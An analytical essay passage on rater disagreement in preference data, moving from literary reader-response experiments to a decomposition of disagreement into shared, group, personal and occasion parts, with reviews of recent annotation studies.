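Readers who didn't know the names preferred Studdert Kennedy, an army chaplain popularly known as "Woodbine Willie", to Donne and Hopkins. (Studdert Kennedy had given his permission cheerfully, and told Richards that no critic could be more slaughterous about the poems than he was himself.)

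Readers came close to unanimity only on Longfellow. On nine of the thirteen poems, the larger side had less than 60% of the readers who took a side, so these readers were more evenly divided than the raters of the goldfish poems. Two such readers chosen at random would agree about Longfellow 90% of the time and about Luce only half the time. These figures rest on percentages that Richards calls rough estimates nobody should rely on. The general pattern probably holds, because changing the percentages by a few points would still leave most of the poems badly split.

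Richards also distrusted his table because people liked and disliked the poems for such different reasons that he thought no count could mean much. Some readers of Bailey's poem attended mainly to what it stated and others mainly to its feeling, and their verdicts also depended on the tone they heard in it. Two favorable verdicts could therefore rest on different readings, which Richards could see because he had the written comments. He advised reading the comments both as statements about a poem and as expressions of what was going on in the commenter's mind. A developer can learn very little about what was going on in a rater's mind from a bare preference label.

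These results are hard for a simple uniformist to explain, since careful readers of the same words came to opposite verdicts. They are also hard to explain for anyone who expects a shared education to produce shared judgments, since most of the writers were studying the same subject at university. But because their backgrounds were so similar, the experiment can't show how much more they would have differed from readers trained elsewhere. They nearly all agreed about Longfellow, which could be due to the poem or to the taste of English students in the 1920s. They also gave only one verdict on each poem, so the table doesn't show how many would have changed their minds a month later.

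### A story one phrase at a time

Richards collected opinions after people had finished reading, but Miall (1990), in *Readers' Responses to Narrative*, tried to record responses as they happened. Twelve second-year students who mainly studied English literature read the opening of "A Summing Up", a short story by Virginia Woolf. Miall divided the opening into 81 phrases and showed them on a computer screen. The students pressed a key for each new phrase, with the previous nine still visible, and said aloud whatever they were thinking. They took between 15 and 45 minutes.

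At the start of the story, Bertram Pritchard, a talkative civil servant, leads Sasha Latham out of a crowded party into the garden. Miall closely analyzed two students, under the names Emma and John, and found that they responded alike in three ways. They mostly paused to interpret the same phrases and passed quickly over the same routine ones. They connected the same distant phrases, such as Sasha's first sense of the open air and her later relief at being with Bertram. They also both predicted that something other than the content of Bertram's talk would matter. Both had begun to suspect this when they laughed at the narrator's remark that if anyone wrote down his conversation, he would seem "intellectually deficient", though Emma suspected it two phrases before John. A little later, the narrator describes something in the sound of Bertram's voice that is independent of his words.

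Their interpretations were less alike. Where the narrator calls Sasha tall, handsome and rather indolent, Emma imagined a confident woman, while John remarked that "handsome" was a bit masculine. Miall concluded that a text largely determines where readers have to interpret, but not what they decide there. He gives the example of Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, where critics agree that the ghosts need interpreting, but some accept them as real, some think the governess is hallucinating, and others believe the point is that nobody can tell. Readers can notice the same things, connect them in the same way and still reach opposite views of a story.

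This supports a modest version of Iser's fixed stars, though the evidence is thin. Miall chose Emma and John because they had said the most, and the other students' recordings showed the same features to a lesser extent. Both were studying literature on the same degree course, so Fish could argue they paused in the same places because they had learned where to pause. Miall had no readers with different training to compare them with. The method may also have created some of the agreement. Readers saw one phrase at a time on a screen, which made them stop at every phrase and made a joke hard to miss. John said he probably wouldn't have found the line about Bertram so funny in a book, where he could have seen the whole page.

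### Whether a reading can belong to one person

Neither experiment settles the dispute between Holland and Fish, who agree that readers use shared conventions but disagree about what determines how they use them. In Holland's later theory, every reader relies on codes that hardly vary, such as the shapes of letters, and on rules that differ between interpretive communities. Each reader applies these codes and rules in a personal style. Two students of the same teacher can apply the same rule about rhyme and reach different conclusions because each uses it to satisfy different needs.

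Fish doesn't accept that a personal style lies behind the conventions. He repeats in his essay on Iser that no reading is purely individual, and traces the categories people perceive with to the communities they belong to. According to Mailloux, Fish's and Holland's theories can both explain why some readers agree and others don't, but only Holland's allows for a response that nobody else shares.

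Fish's argument doesn't rule out such a response. He may be right that people learn all their rules for reading from others, but one person's combination of rules may still be unique. A rater might have learned from a schoolteacher that short poems should rhyme, from a brother with an aquarium that goldfish can remember things for months, and from a comedy class that an old joke needs a new twist. Thousands of people follow each of these rules, but perhaps nobody else follows all three or gives them the same weight. Fish could call this an unusual set of memberships, and Holland could call it a style. Holland would still have to show that the combination came from a lasting personality and not just from who happened to teach the rater what. A developer could leave that question open, because in either case other raters' labels wouldn't predict this rater's choices well.

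## Splitting disagreement into its sources

How well other people's labels predict a rater's choice depends on what influenced that choice. Shared, group, personal and temporary influences can all affect a single choice, so it helps to write them as a sum and work out what evidence is needed to measure each one.

### Four parts of a choice

Let a rater's leaning on a comparison be positive if it favors response A and negative if it favors B. Then

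leaning = shared part + group part + personal part + occasion part

The shared part is the same for everyone who judges the pair. The group part is how the rater's group departs from the shared part, and the personal part is how the rater consistently departs from the group. The occasion part changes each time the rater answers. By convention, the group parts average zero over the whole rater pool, the personal parts within each group, and the occasion parts for each rater. Without this convention, we could move an amount from one part to another without changing the sum.

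For a hypothetical rater of the goldfish poems, the shared part is +0.4 because poem A is more plainly optimistic. She reads a lot of modern verse, and readers like her find couplets childish (−0.7). She also keeps goldfish and dislikes the myth about their memory (+0.5). These add up to a stable leaning of +0.2, a slight preference for A. On a morning when she has already read thirty rhyming poems, an occasion part of −0.4 lowers the total to −0.2, and she chooses B, which is all the dataset records.

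Each theory of reading predicts which part is largest. Uniformists expect the shared part to dominate. Fish's account predicts a large group part, but nobody knows the groups in advance and they overlap. The schoolteacher who also reads modern poetry, for example, would need two group parts. Holland's theory predicts a large personal part. The standard view of disagreement as noise allows for only a shared part and an occasion part.

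A good fit by the Bradley–Terry model is no evidence for the noise view, because stable differences between raters can produce the same formula. If the occasion part follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact chance of a positive leaning, with the shared part as the gap between the two scores. The formula works equally well if raters never change their minds but their stable differences follow the same distribution.

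The four parts describe patterns in people's choices, and one pattern can have several causes. A large group part could come from shared training, as Fish would expect, or from similar temperaments, so it wouldn't refute Holland. The parts also don't separate what raters want from how they understand the question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of three raters, one of whom takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third actionable. Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same criterion means different things to different people. Each rater could be consistent, so repeating the comparisons would only confirm that they differ. Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the instructions here and save personalization for real differences in values. To tell the two cases apart, a developer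 has to find out how raters understood the criterion, for instance by asking them.

### Three pools with the same split

Three large hypothetical rater pools each split 60–40 on every comparison, and each comparison has its own prompt and pair of responses. In pool A, raters choose at random each time, picking the more popular response with probability 0.6. In pool B, 60% of the raters belong to one camp and 40% to another, and the two camps always take opposite sides. In pool C, each rater has a fixed preference on every comparison, but these preferences are unrelated across raters and across comparisons.

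The rate at which two raters agree on a comparison depends only on the split, so it is 52% in all three pools, as it was for the goldfish poems. The Bradley–Terry model also fits the same score gap as before.

| | Pool A: fresh answers | Pool B: two camps | Pool C: fixed personal tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree on a comparison | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Bradley–Terry score gap | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
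| One rater gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Two raters who agreed on one comparison agree on the next | 52% | 100% | 52% |
| Two raters who disagreed on one comparison agree on the next | 52% | 0% | 52% |

A developer can distinguish pool A from the other two by asking the same rater for a second answer about the same comparison. The developer has to follow the same raters across different comparisons to distinguish pool B from pool C. After ten comparisons, any two raters in pool B will have agreed on all ten or on none. In pools A and C, only about one pair in 700 would agree on all ten.

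We can split the choices in each pool into the four parts by scoring each choice +1 for the popular response and −1 for the other, and treating the choice itself as the leaning. The shared part is the average, which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in every pool. In pool A, the rest is all occasion. In pool B, it is all group, +0.8 for the large camp and −1.2 for the small one. In pool C, the same two figures are personal parts. The average squared choice is 1, and the shared part contributes only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so none of the pools fits the uniformist view. In pools B and C, no rater has a leaning of 0.2, so the shared part is just an average of people who disagree.

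Real pools presumably mix blocs of raters who share a reading, raters with idiosyncratic readings, and raters who would answer differently if asked again. The hypothetical pools are useful because a developer could have any of them and see the same agreement rate.

### The data each part needs

Public preference data usually has one label per pair, which isn't enough to identify even the shared part. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 labels, each from a different rater on a different pair of poems, one rhymed and one unrhymed, and 60% favor the rhymed poem. Raters might split 60–40 on every pair, as in the three pools, or they might be unanimous on every pair and prefer the rhymed poem in 60% of them. The labels would look the same in both cases, even though the shared part is small in the first and is everything in the second. A reward model has to infer the split from similar pairs, so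 its estimate depends partly on which pairs it treats as similar.

With several raters per pair, anonymous labels are enough to measure the average choice but nothing more. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that this holds for any number of raters. They measure stable disagreement as the variance between raters' own long-run average choices. With a 60–40 split, this variance could be anything from 0, as in pool A, to 0.96, as in pools B and C. If two pools have the same split but differ in stable disagreement, any test that uses only anonymous labels will misidentify at least one of them at least half the time. So a developer can't use such labels to justify either averaging the disagreement away or personalizing the model.

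Saravanan and colleagues also allow for raters who have no preference and choose at random because they have to answer. If 100 raters split 60–40 in favor of A, up to 80 of them could be choosing at random, splitting 40–40, while the other 20 all prefer A. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. The simplest way to find out how common non-attitudes are is to let raters decline to choose, although they may also decline because the responses are tied, they object to both, or they can't compare them.

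Asking raters the same question twice makes it possible to measure stable disagreement. Two raters can disagree because of stable differences between them or because of the occasion, but one rater's two answers can differ only because of the occasion. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater gives different answers, is exactly half the stable disagreement. In pool A this difference is 48% − 48%, or zero. In pools B and C it is 48% − 0%, which gives a stable disagreement of 0.96. Suppose that in a mixed pool two raters disagree 35% of the time and one rater contradicts their own earlier answer 20% of the time. Then (35 − 20)/35, or about 43%, of the disagreement between raters is stable, and the rest comes from the occasion.

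This calculation assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the stable leaning. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem more stable than they are. A longer gap between sessions reduces that problem but gives people time to change their minds. The method also needs many raters. The worst-case formula in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* requires about 880 raters who answer twice and 3,500 who answer once to estimate the stable disagreement on a single comparison to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. An ordinary standard-error calculation suggests that around 100 repeats would often be enough. That is still a lot for one comparison, so in practice a developer would repeat a sample of comparisons and average the results.

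Everyone in pools B and C is perfectly consistent, so repeats can't distinguish the two pools. To find a group part, the developer needs to know which labels came from the same rater, and raters need to judge many of the same comparisons. Ten shared comparisons are plenty for camps as rigid as those in pool B. If members of the same camp agreed 55% of the time and members of opposite camps 45%, two raters would need to share about 400 comparisons before the difference could be distinguished from chance. An analysis can combine weak evidence from many raters, so nobody has to label that many, but a handful of labels per person won't reveal weak groups. The personal part is the stable disagreement minus the group part, so measuring it requires both shared comparisons and repeats.

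*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) offers a less demanding design. It proves that the usual estimation methods can't recover the variance between types of user from anonymous labels, but that linking pairs of labels from the same person is enough. The two labels can concern different comparisons. A model learns how often one person makes both choices, and the developer uses it to predict the result for two identical comparisons. This works if tastes carry over from one comparison to another. In pool C they don't, so linked labels on different comparisons would look the same as in pool A, and only asking the same person to judge the same comparison again would reveal the fixed preferences. A developer who only wants to predict new choices loses little by missing them, because a preference that applies to one pair of poems doesn't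 help predict the choice between the next pair.

A different solution is to offer three responses instead of two. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers two equal camps with exactly opposite tastes. Together they split 50–50 on every pair, as raters choosing at random would, so one binary label per person can't reveal the camps. But suppose the developer offers three poems, one in strict couplets, one with a few rhymes and one with none. Raters choosing at random would pick each poem a third of the time, while those who love rhyme would pick the couplets, those who hate it would pick the unrhymed poem, and nobody would pick the middle one.

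The general proof assumes that a rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as rhyme or length, and that the occasion part follows a known curve. Three-way choices can then reveal how tastes for those features vary across the pool, but they wouldn't reveal the unconnected preferences of pool C. In a simulation with two opposed personality types and a third type, Chidambaram and colleagues trained models on one choice per simulated user. Accuracy for the opposed types was 52% and 55% with two-way choices and 58% for both with three-way choices. Models trained with the types known reached 76% and 77%, so the third response closed less than half of the gap.

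### Multilevel models

In a real dataset, each rater judges only some of the comparisons, and raters seldom judge the same ones. Multilevel models can estimate how much each source contributes to disagreement from such incomplete data. Statisticians call the data cross-classified because each label belongs to one rater and one comparison, but raters aren't grouped within comparisons as pupils are within schools. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) point out in *Who and What?* that most studies of differences between annotators ignore this structure. Their analyses can then treat a hundred labels from one strict rater as if they came from a hundred people.

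The basic model gives every rater and every comparison its own adjustment, called a random intercept. It assumes the raters' adjustments come from one bell-shaped distribution and the comparisons' from another, and it estimates the width of each. The squared width, called a variance component, measures how much the raters or the comparisons contribute to the differences between labels.

The model also pulls its estimate for each rater toward the average, most strongly for raters with few labels. Suppose raters choose the rhymed poem 60% of the time on average, and the model gives this average the weight of ten labels. A rater who has chosen the rhymed poem five times out of five gets an estimate of (6 + 5)/15, or 73%. A rater who has chosen it fifty times out of fifty gets (6 + 50)/60, or 93%. This method is called partial pooling. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more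 than 110 works on annotator disagreement, describes it as common and as the most expressive of the approaches it compares.

A random intercept for each rater is of little use for preference labels. In ratings, it measures how generous a person is. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* gives the example of two people who rate the same three images 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7. They rank the images in the same order, so in a forced choice between any two they would pick the same one, and the difference in generosity would disappear. In preference data, a rater's intercept mostly measures a habit such as favoring the left-hand response. To capture taste, the model needs an adjustment for each combination of rater and comparison, or for each rater's liking for a feature such as rhyme.

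Researchers who study taste in faces, voices and art have long used the first of these. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* counts only the combination of person and target as idiosyncratic, because a person's overall level may reflect either taste or a way of using the scale. With one answer per combination, the model can't separate a person's stable response to a target from variation between occasions, so both end up in the residual, the variance that no term in the model explains. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* collected ratings in two sessions, which makes the separation possible. If the developer knows the groups, the model can also include an adjustment for each combination of group and comparison. If not, the developer can use other methods to look for groups in the labels.

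Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, uses the same variance components to plan how much data to collect. A researcher estimates how much variance comes from people, items, occasions and their combinations, then calculates how much error would remain with more of each. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) applies the theory to college students' opinions. For one group of students, the component for the combination of person, occasion and item falls from 1.563 for a single answer to 0.391 for the average of four answers and 0.063 for the average of 25.

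If the developer asked the raters in pool A repeatedly, each one's average would move closer to 0.2. Doing the same in pool B would add no information, because each rater would repeat their first answer. Recruiting more raters from one camp would only give a more precise estimate of that camp's view.

The estimates also depend on which terms the model includes. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' medical answers met written criteria. Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained 2.4% of the variance and differences between the criteria explained 15.8%, leaving a residual of 81.8%. They interpret the residual as physicians' differing reactions to particular cases plus occasion noise. This attributes too much variance to those two sources, because their model has no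 term for the individual case. The residual therefore also includes variance from cases where physicians agree, such as when they all judge that an answer fails a criterion most answers meet.

Their other figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, which implies that about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18 comes from physicians judging the same case differently. So about 23 of the 82 percentage points are differences between cases that physicians agree about, and belong to the shared part. The remaining 59 points mix the group, personal and occasion parts, and only repeated judgments could separate the occasion part from the other two.

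*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses richer data from far fewer people. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, and explained their answers. Two months later they judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own. On the multilevel model's scale, differences in how strictly people judged account for about 21% of the variance in approval, differences between items for 17%, and particular pairings of labeler and judge for 4%. Most of the rest is residual. Chew and colleagues treat consistent approval between particular people as a sign of interpretive subcommunities.

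Four people are too few to show much about communities, and 4 of the 16 pairings match a person with themself. Some of the 4% may therefore be personal rather than shared by a group, because it comes from people who still agreed with their own reasoning two months later. Chew and colleagues add that two annotators may agree because they learned from the same guidelines or rely on the same shortcut, and that the components are hard to separate with few annotators and few repeats.

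### When a stable difference counts as noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein proposed a different division in their 2021 book *Noise*. They were writing about professionals such as judges, doctors and insurance underwriters, whose decisions should not depend on who handles the case. Level noise is a difference in overall severity, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when a generally lenient judge is hard on shoplifters. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments from one time to another.

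Level noise mostly disappears from preference labels, because a forced choice doesn't record how harshly a rater scores. Nearly all stable disagreement between raters would therefore count as pattern noise, including both the split between the two camps in pool B and the private tastes in pool C. The scheme has no separate category for differences between communities of readers, and it classifies as error the stable differences that interested Fish and Holland.

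In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony defined noise as unwanted variability in professional judgments. He stressed the word "unwanted" because variability is sometimes harmless or even desirable. His example of unwanted variability is two doctors who give the same patient different diagnoses, since at least one of them must be wrong. Whoever applies this definition must decide which differences are unwanted. A company that pays raters to apply a detailed style guide could reasonably treat one rater's dislike of couplets as noise. But if the company wants to know which poems people enjoy, that dislike is part of what it is trying to measure.

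To measure how much noise adds to error, Kahneman and colleagues use a formula in which the average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. The formula needs a true value to measure errors against. In pool B, a developer who used the average of 0.2 as the true value would find the large camp wrong by 0.8 on every comparison and the small camp wrong by 1.2. Averaging would remove the disagreement between the camps as if it were noise and leave a slight preference that nobody in the pool holds.

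## What raters disagree about, and when they contradict themselves

Most published preference datasets keep only one label per pair, so outsiders can't tell which of the three hypothetical pools they resemble. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose makers had released only combined labels. They found that raters often disagreed about which response was better, mostly over things like length and layout, where neither side was plainly wrong. But the labels don't show which raters would have answered differently the next day, and researchers who have asked people twice have found that many contradict themselves.

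### Pairs that divide raters

MultiPref contains about 10,000 response pairs. Four raters compared each pair, chose a response or declared a tie, and marked any preference as significant or slight. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. For each pair, three to five raters scored the two responses separately on a scale of 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a gap of one point between a rater's scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They also restored the pairs with high disagreement, which the public release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

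A pair of responses shows diverging preferences if raters disagree about which is better and at least one rater has more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 therefore has fewer diverging pairs, but its raters are more often strongly opposed on them.

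Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better", a disagreement between opposite ends counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the weighted disagreement was 73% and 61%, respectively, of what chance would produce. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the datasets, because the prompts, scales and raters differed. MultiPref used 189 people from the recruitment site Prolific, and HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 from the labeling company Scale AI.

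Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why raters disagreed, and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
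| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response used 356 words to list factors to consider, while the other used 53 and concluded that it depends on the person. Underspecified prompts also divide raters, because two responses can both do what the user asked under different interpretations of the request. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduced itself as a robust and scalable database, while the other displayed a database's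 command prompt and waited for input.

If the percentages rest on 100 pairs, a figure of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The percentages also depend on how the prompts were chosen. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection designed to test for harmful answers, which probably explains why disputes over refusals are much more common there. When three of the researchers separately classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, which indicates moderate agreement about why the raters had disagreed.

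Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to "individual predilections" rather than to error. They make a good case that most of it isn't plain error, but they can't show that the predilections are individual, because their categories describe the responses and not the raters. Suppose two raters preferred the short answer about the necklace. They might both be impatient, they might both have learned to write brief replies in a customer service job, or one of them might have been tired. The disagreement would be classified under verbosity in every case, although the preference would be personal in the first, shared by a group in the second and temporary in the third.

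The study also lacks a comparison with pairs on which raters agreed. Most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length, so some disagreements attributed to verbosity may have had another cause, such as carelessness. MultiPref's raters judged an average of 225 examples each, which might be enough to check whether the same people keep choosing the shorter answer and whether those people also agree about headings and bullet points. This matters for training because standard reward models scored pairs that divided raters almost as decisively as pairs on which raters agreed.

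### The same raters in two formats

If some response pairs are ambiguous, they should divide raters however the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs from Anthropic's early dialogue data. At separate times, 33 students on a graduate computer science course scored each response on its own from 1 to 5 and chose between the two responses or declared no preference. The same two students judged a given pair in both formats. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

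Dsouza and Kovatchev found that choices were no more reliable than scores, although developers usually collect choices because they expect them to be. Two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs when they chose directly and on 54% when the researchers derived the verdict from the students' scores. Corrected for chance, agreement was almost equal, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for scores.

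The scoring and choice formats mostly produced ambiguity on different pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the students were three or more points apart, which was true of about 10% of scores and 13% of choices. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with very roughly 0.1 to 0.15 expected by chance, so a few pairs seem to be hard in either format. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled the labels from both formats, agreement on the ambiguous pairs rose from far below chance but stayed slightly below it.

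The students also disagreed with themselves. A student's ratings and direct choices matched on only 60% of pairs, barely more than the 59% for two different students who chose directly. Ties account for much of the mismatch, since a student who had rated both responses a 4 might still pick one when asked to choose. Students reversed their preference on 12% of pairs, whereas two students who chose directly preferred opposite responses on 19%.

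Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the pair. This may be right, but no students in their experiment repeated the same format, so we can't distinguish students influenced by the format from those who would have changed their minds anyway. If students had repeated each format, Dsouza and Kovatchev could have subtracted ordinary occasion noise and seen how much the format explained.

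### When both answers are acceptable

"Disagreement" can be a misleading word for these differences. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends "variation" instead, because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. A forced choice can also make compatible views look like a conflict. Two people who like both goldfish poems may pick different ones when they have to choose, and the dataset then records them as disagreeing.

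Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed the forced choice by showing 20 Malaysians three chatbot responses to each prompt and letting them accept any number, including none. The prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work, and three people judged the responses to each prompt. Chua and colleagues use the year of the country's independence to show how two answers can both be right. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963.

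Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgments. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had the approval of two of the three judges. Chua and colleagues call the extra responses a hidden consensus, because a method that keeps only the winner would discard them.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. By a stricter count, all three judges accepted the same two or more responses for 21% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The counts show that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that they agree about which ones.

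The written reasons are better evidence. One prompt concerned a village proverb that someone might take as an insult. All three judges accepted a response with practical advice, and two of them also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation. A dataset that kept only the winning response would lose this second reading.

The study also shows that the choice of a winner can be arbitrary. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more responses tied for first place. After Chua and colleagues broke the ties, the responses labeled A had won 57 prompts and those labeled B only 36, although B had more acceptances overall (220 to 212). A forced choice between two responses can also produce a winner when the rater is nearly indifferent. But a rater can find two responses acceptable and still firmly prefer one, and a yes-or-no question about acceptability misses that preference. A developer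 who wants to know both which responses are acceptable and which are preferred has to ask both questions.

### Disagreement that better methods can remove

Some disagreement is worth removing before anyone interprets it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label. Whether a true label exists depends on the task. If two people count how often the name Susan appears in a document and get different totals, at least one has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, they may be drawing on different experiences, and Kraus and Kroll would keep both answers.

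Raters make some ordinary mistakes even on subjective tasks. Kraus and Kroll recommend training raters with practice rounds, keeping sessions short, and running a small pilot first. The pilot is the most useful step for interpreting disagreement, because if raters stop disagreeing once the researcher clarifies an instruction, the instruction probably caused the disagreement.

Their advice could reduce several of the causes of disagreement listed in *Diverging Preferences*. Raters with the time and tools to check facts should miss fewer hallucinations. If they knew what the user wanted from the PostgreSQL game, they would have less reason to disagree about it. A developer could also settle the disputes about verbosity by telling raters to prefer short answers, but the labels would then record the developer's taste.

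Kraus and Kroll warn against pursuing agreement too far. They describe a University of California, Los Angeles, project that sorted television shows by how violent they were. The researchers focused so much on getting their coders to agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Agreement among the coders was very high, but few viewers would have grouped the two shows together.

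### Asking the same person twice

We do not expect people to agree on matters of taste, such as a favorite ice cream flavor. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) therefore recommends checking whether raters are consistent with themselves as well as measuring whether they agree with each other. It notes that earlier work on labeling hate speech lacked such self-consistency checks. *Consistency Is Key* (2025), by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, extends the idea to language data more generally and proposes using self-agreement to separate the sources of variation in labels.

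*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports both how much raters agreed with one another and how much they agreed with themselves on one task. Raters identified techniques of social influence in texts, then labeled some of the texts again after a long stretch of other work. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but can give partial credit when two sets of labels overlap. Alpha between raters was 0.32 the first time and 0.33 the second. It averaged 0.44 between a rater's own two sets of labels. Experts agreed with themselves more than non-experts did (0.51 against 0.39), and they also agreed more with one another.

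These raters agreed with themselves slightly more than with each other. If chance disagreement is about the same in both comparisons, disagreement between raters was about 0.68 of the chance level and disagreement within a rater about 0.56. The stable share of the disagreement between raters is then (0.68 − 0.56)/0.68, or about 18%. This estimate is probably too low, because the raters practiced between the two rounds and some of the changes in their labels may have been improvements. The task was classification, so the share could be quite different for preference labels.

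### No opinion, or an opinion formed on the spot

A rater who gives two different answers may have had no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues base their case for this on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Later researchers explained that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey adds a "don't know" option, the distribution of answers can change dramatically. Well-informed people can have these non-attitudes too, because they may never have thought about the particular question.

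Other people form a preference only when someone asks. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, because people assemble it from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. People also sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher score, which may explain some of the reversals among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students.

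A non-attitude contains no information about what the rater values, but a constructed preference contains some, so a developer should treat them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater would choose response A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference. They object when the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as which response the rater saw first.

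### Contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues checked two existing datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. *PluriHarms* (2026) acknowledges that these scores don't fully capture harm in realistic conversations, and that its raters were all in the United States. Neither dataset was built to test consistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same rater had judged. They counted a difference of at least 15 points between the two scores as a contradiction.

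The reported contradiction rate in PRISM is 19.9%, or 136 of 683 such pairs, but the median rater's rate is 56.4%. Both figures could be correct, because the pooled rate counts every pair equally and the median counts every rater equally. Suppose one rater contradicts herself on 10 of 100 pairs, and two others each do so on one of two pairs. The pooled rate is 12 out of 104, or 12%, while the median rater's rate is 50%. In PluriHarms, where nearly all the raters judged the same prompts, the two rates are close, at 35.7% and 36.7%.

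But unequal numbers of pairs probably aren't the main reason for the gap in PRISM. A robustness check in the appendix includes 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, with a pooled rate of 54.9%, close to the median. The 19.9% and the 56.4% therefore seem to come from different sets of pairs. The reported average difference of 23.7 points also fits the larger set better. If four-fifths of the differences were below 15 points, the rest would have to average at least 58 for the overall average to reach 23.7.

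In the larger set, the software matched prompts but not responses, so many of the pairs probably consist of two different responses to one prompt. A rater who gives a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 hasn't contradicted herself. Even in the smaller set, 135 of the 136 contradictions involved identical prompts, but only 65 involved identical responses as well. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often people change their minds.

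Under the strictest comparison, 44 cases remain in which a rater gave an identical response, from the same model to the same prompt, two scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
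| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

The greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is a striking example, since it is hard to imagine what a person could come to like or dislike so much about it. The 44 cases show that people do contradict themselves, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues examined only the contradictions and don't report how many exact repeats received consistent scores.

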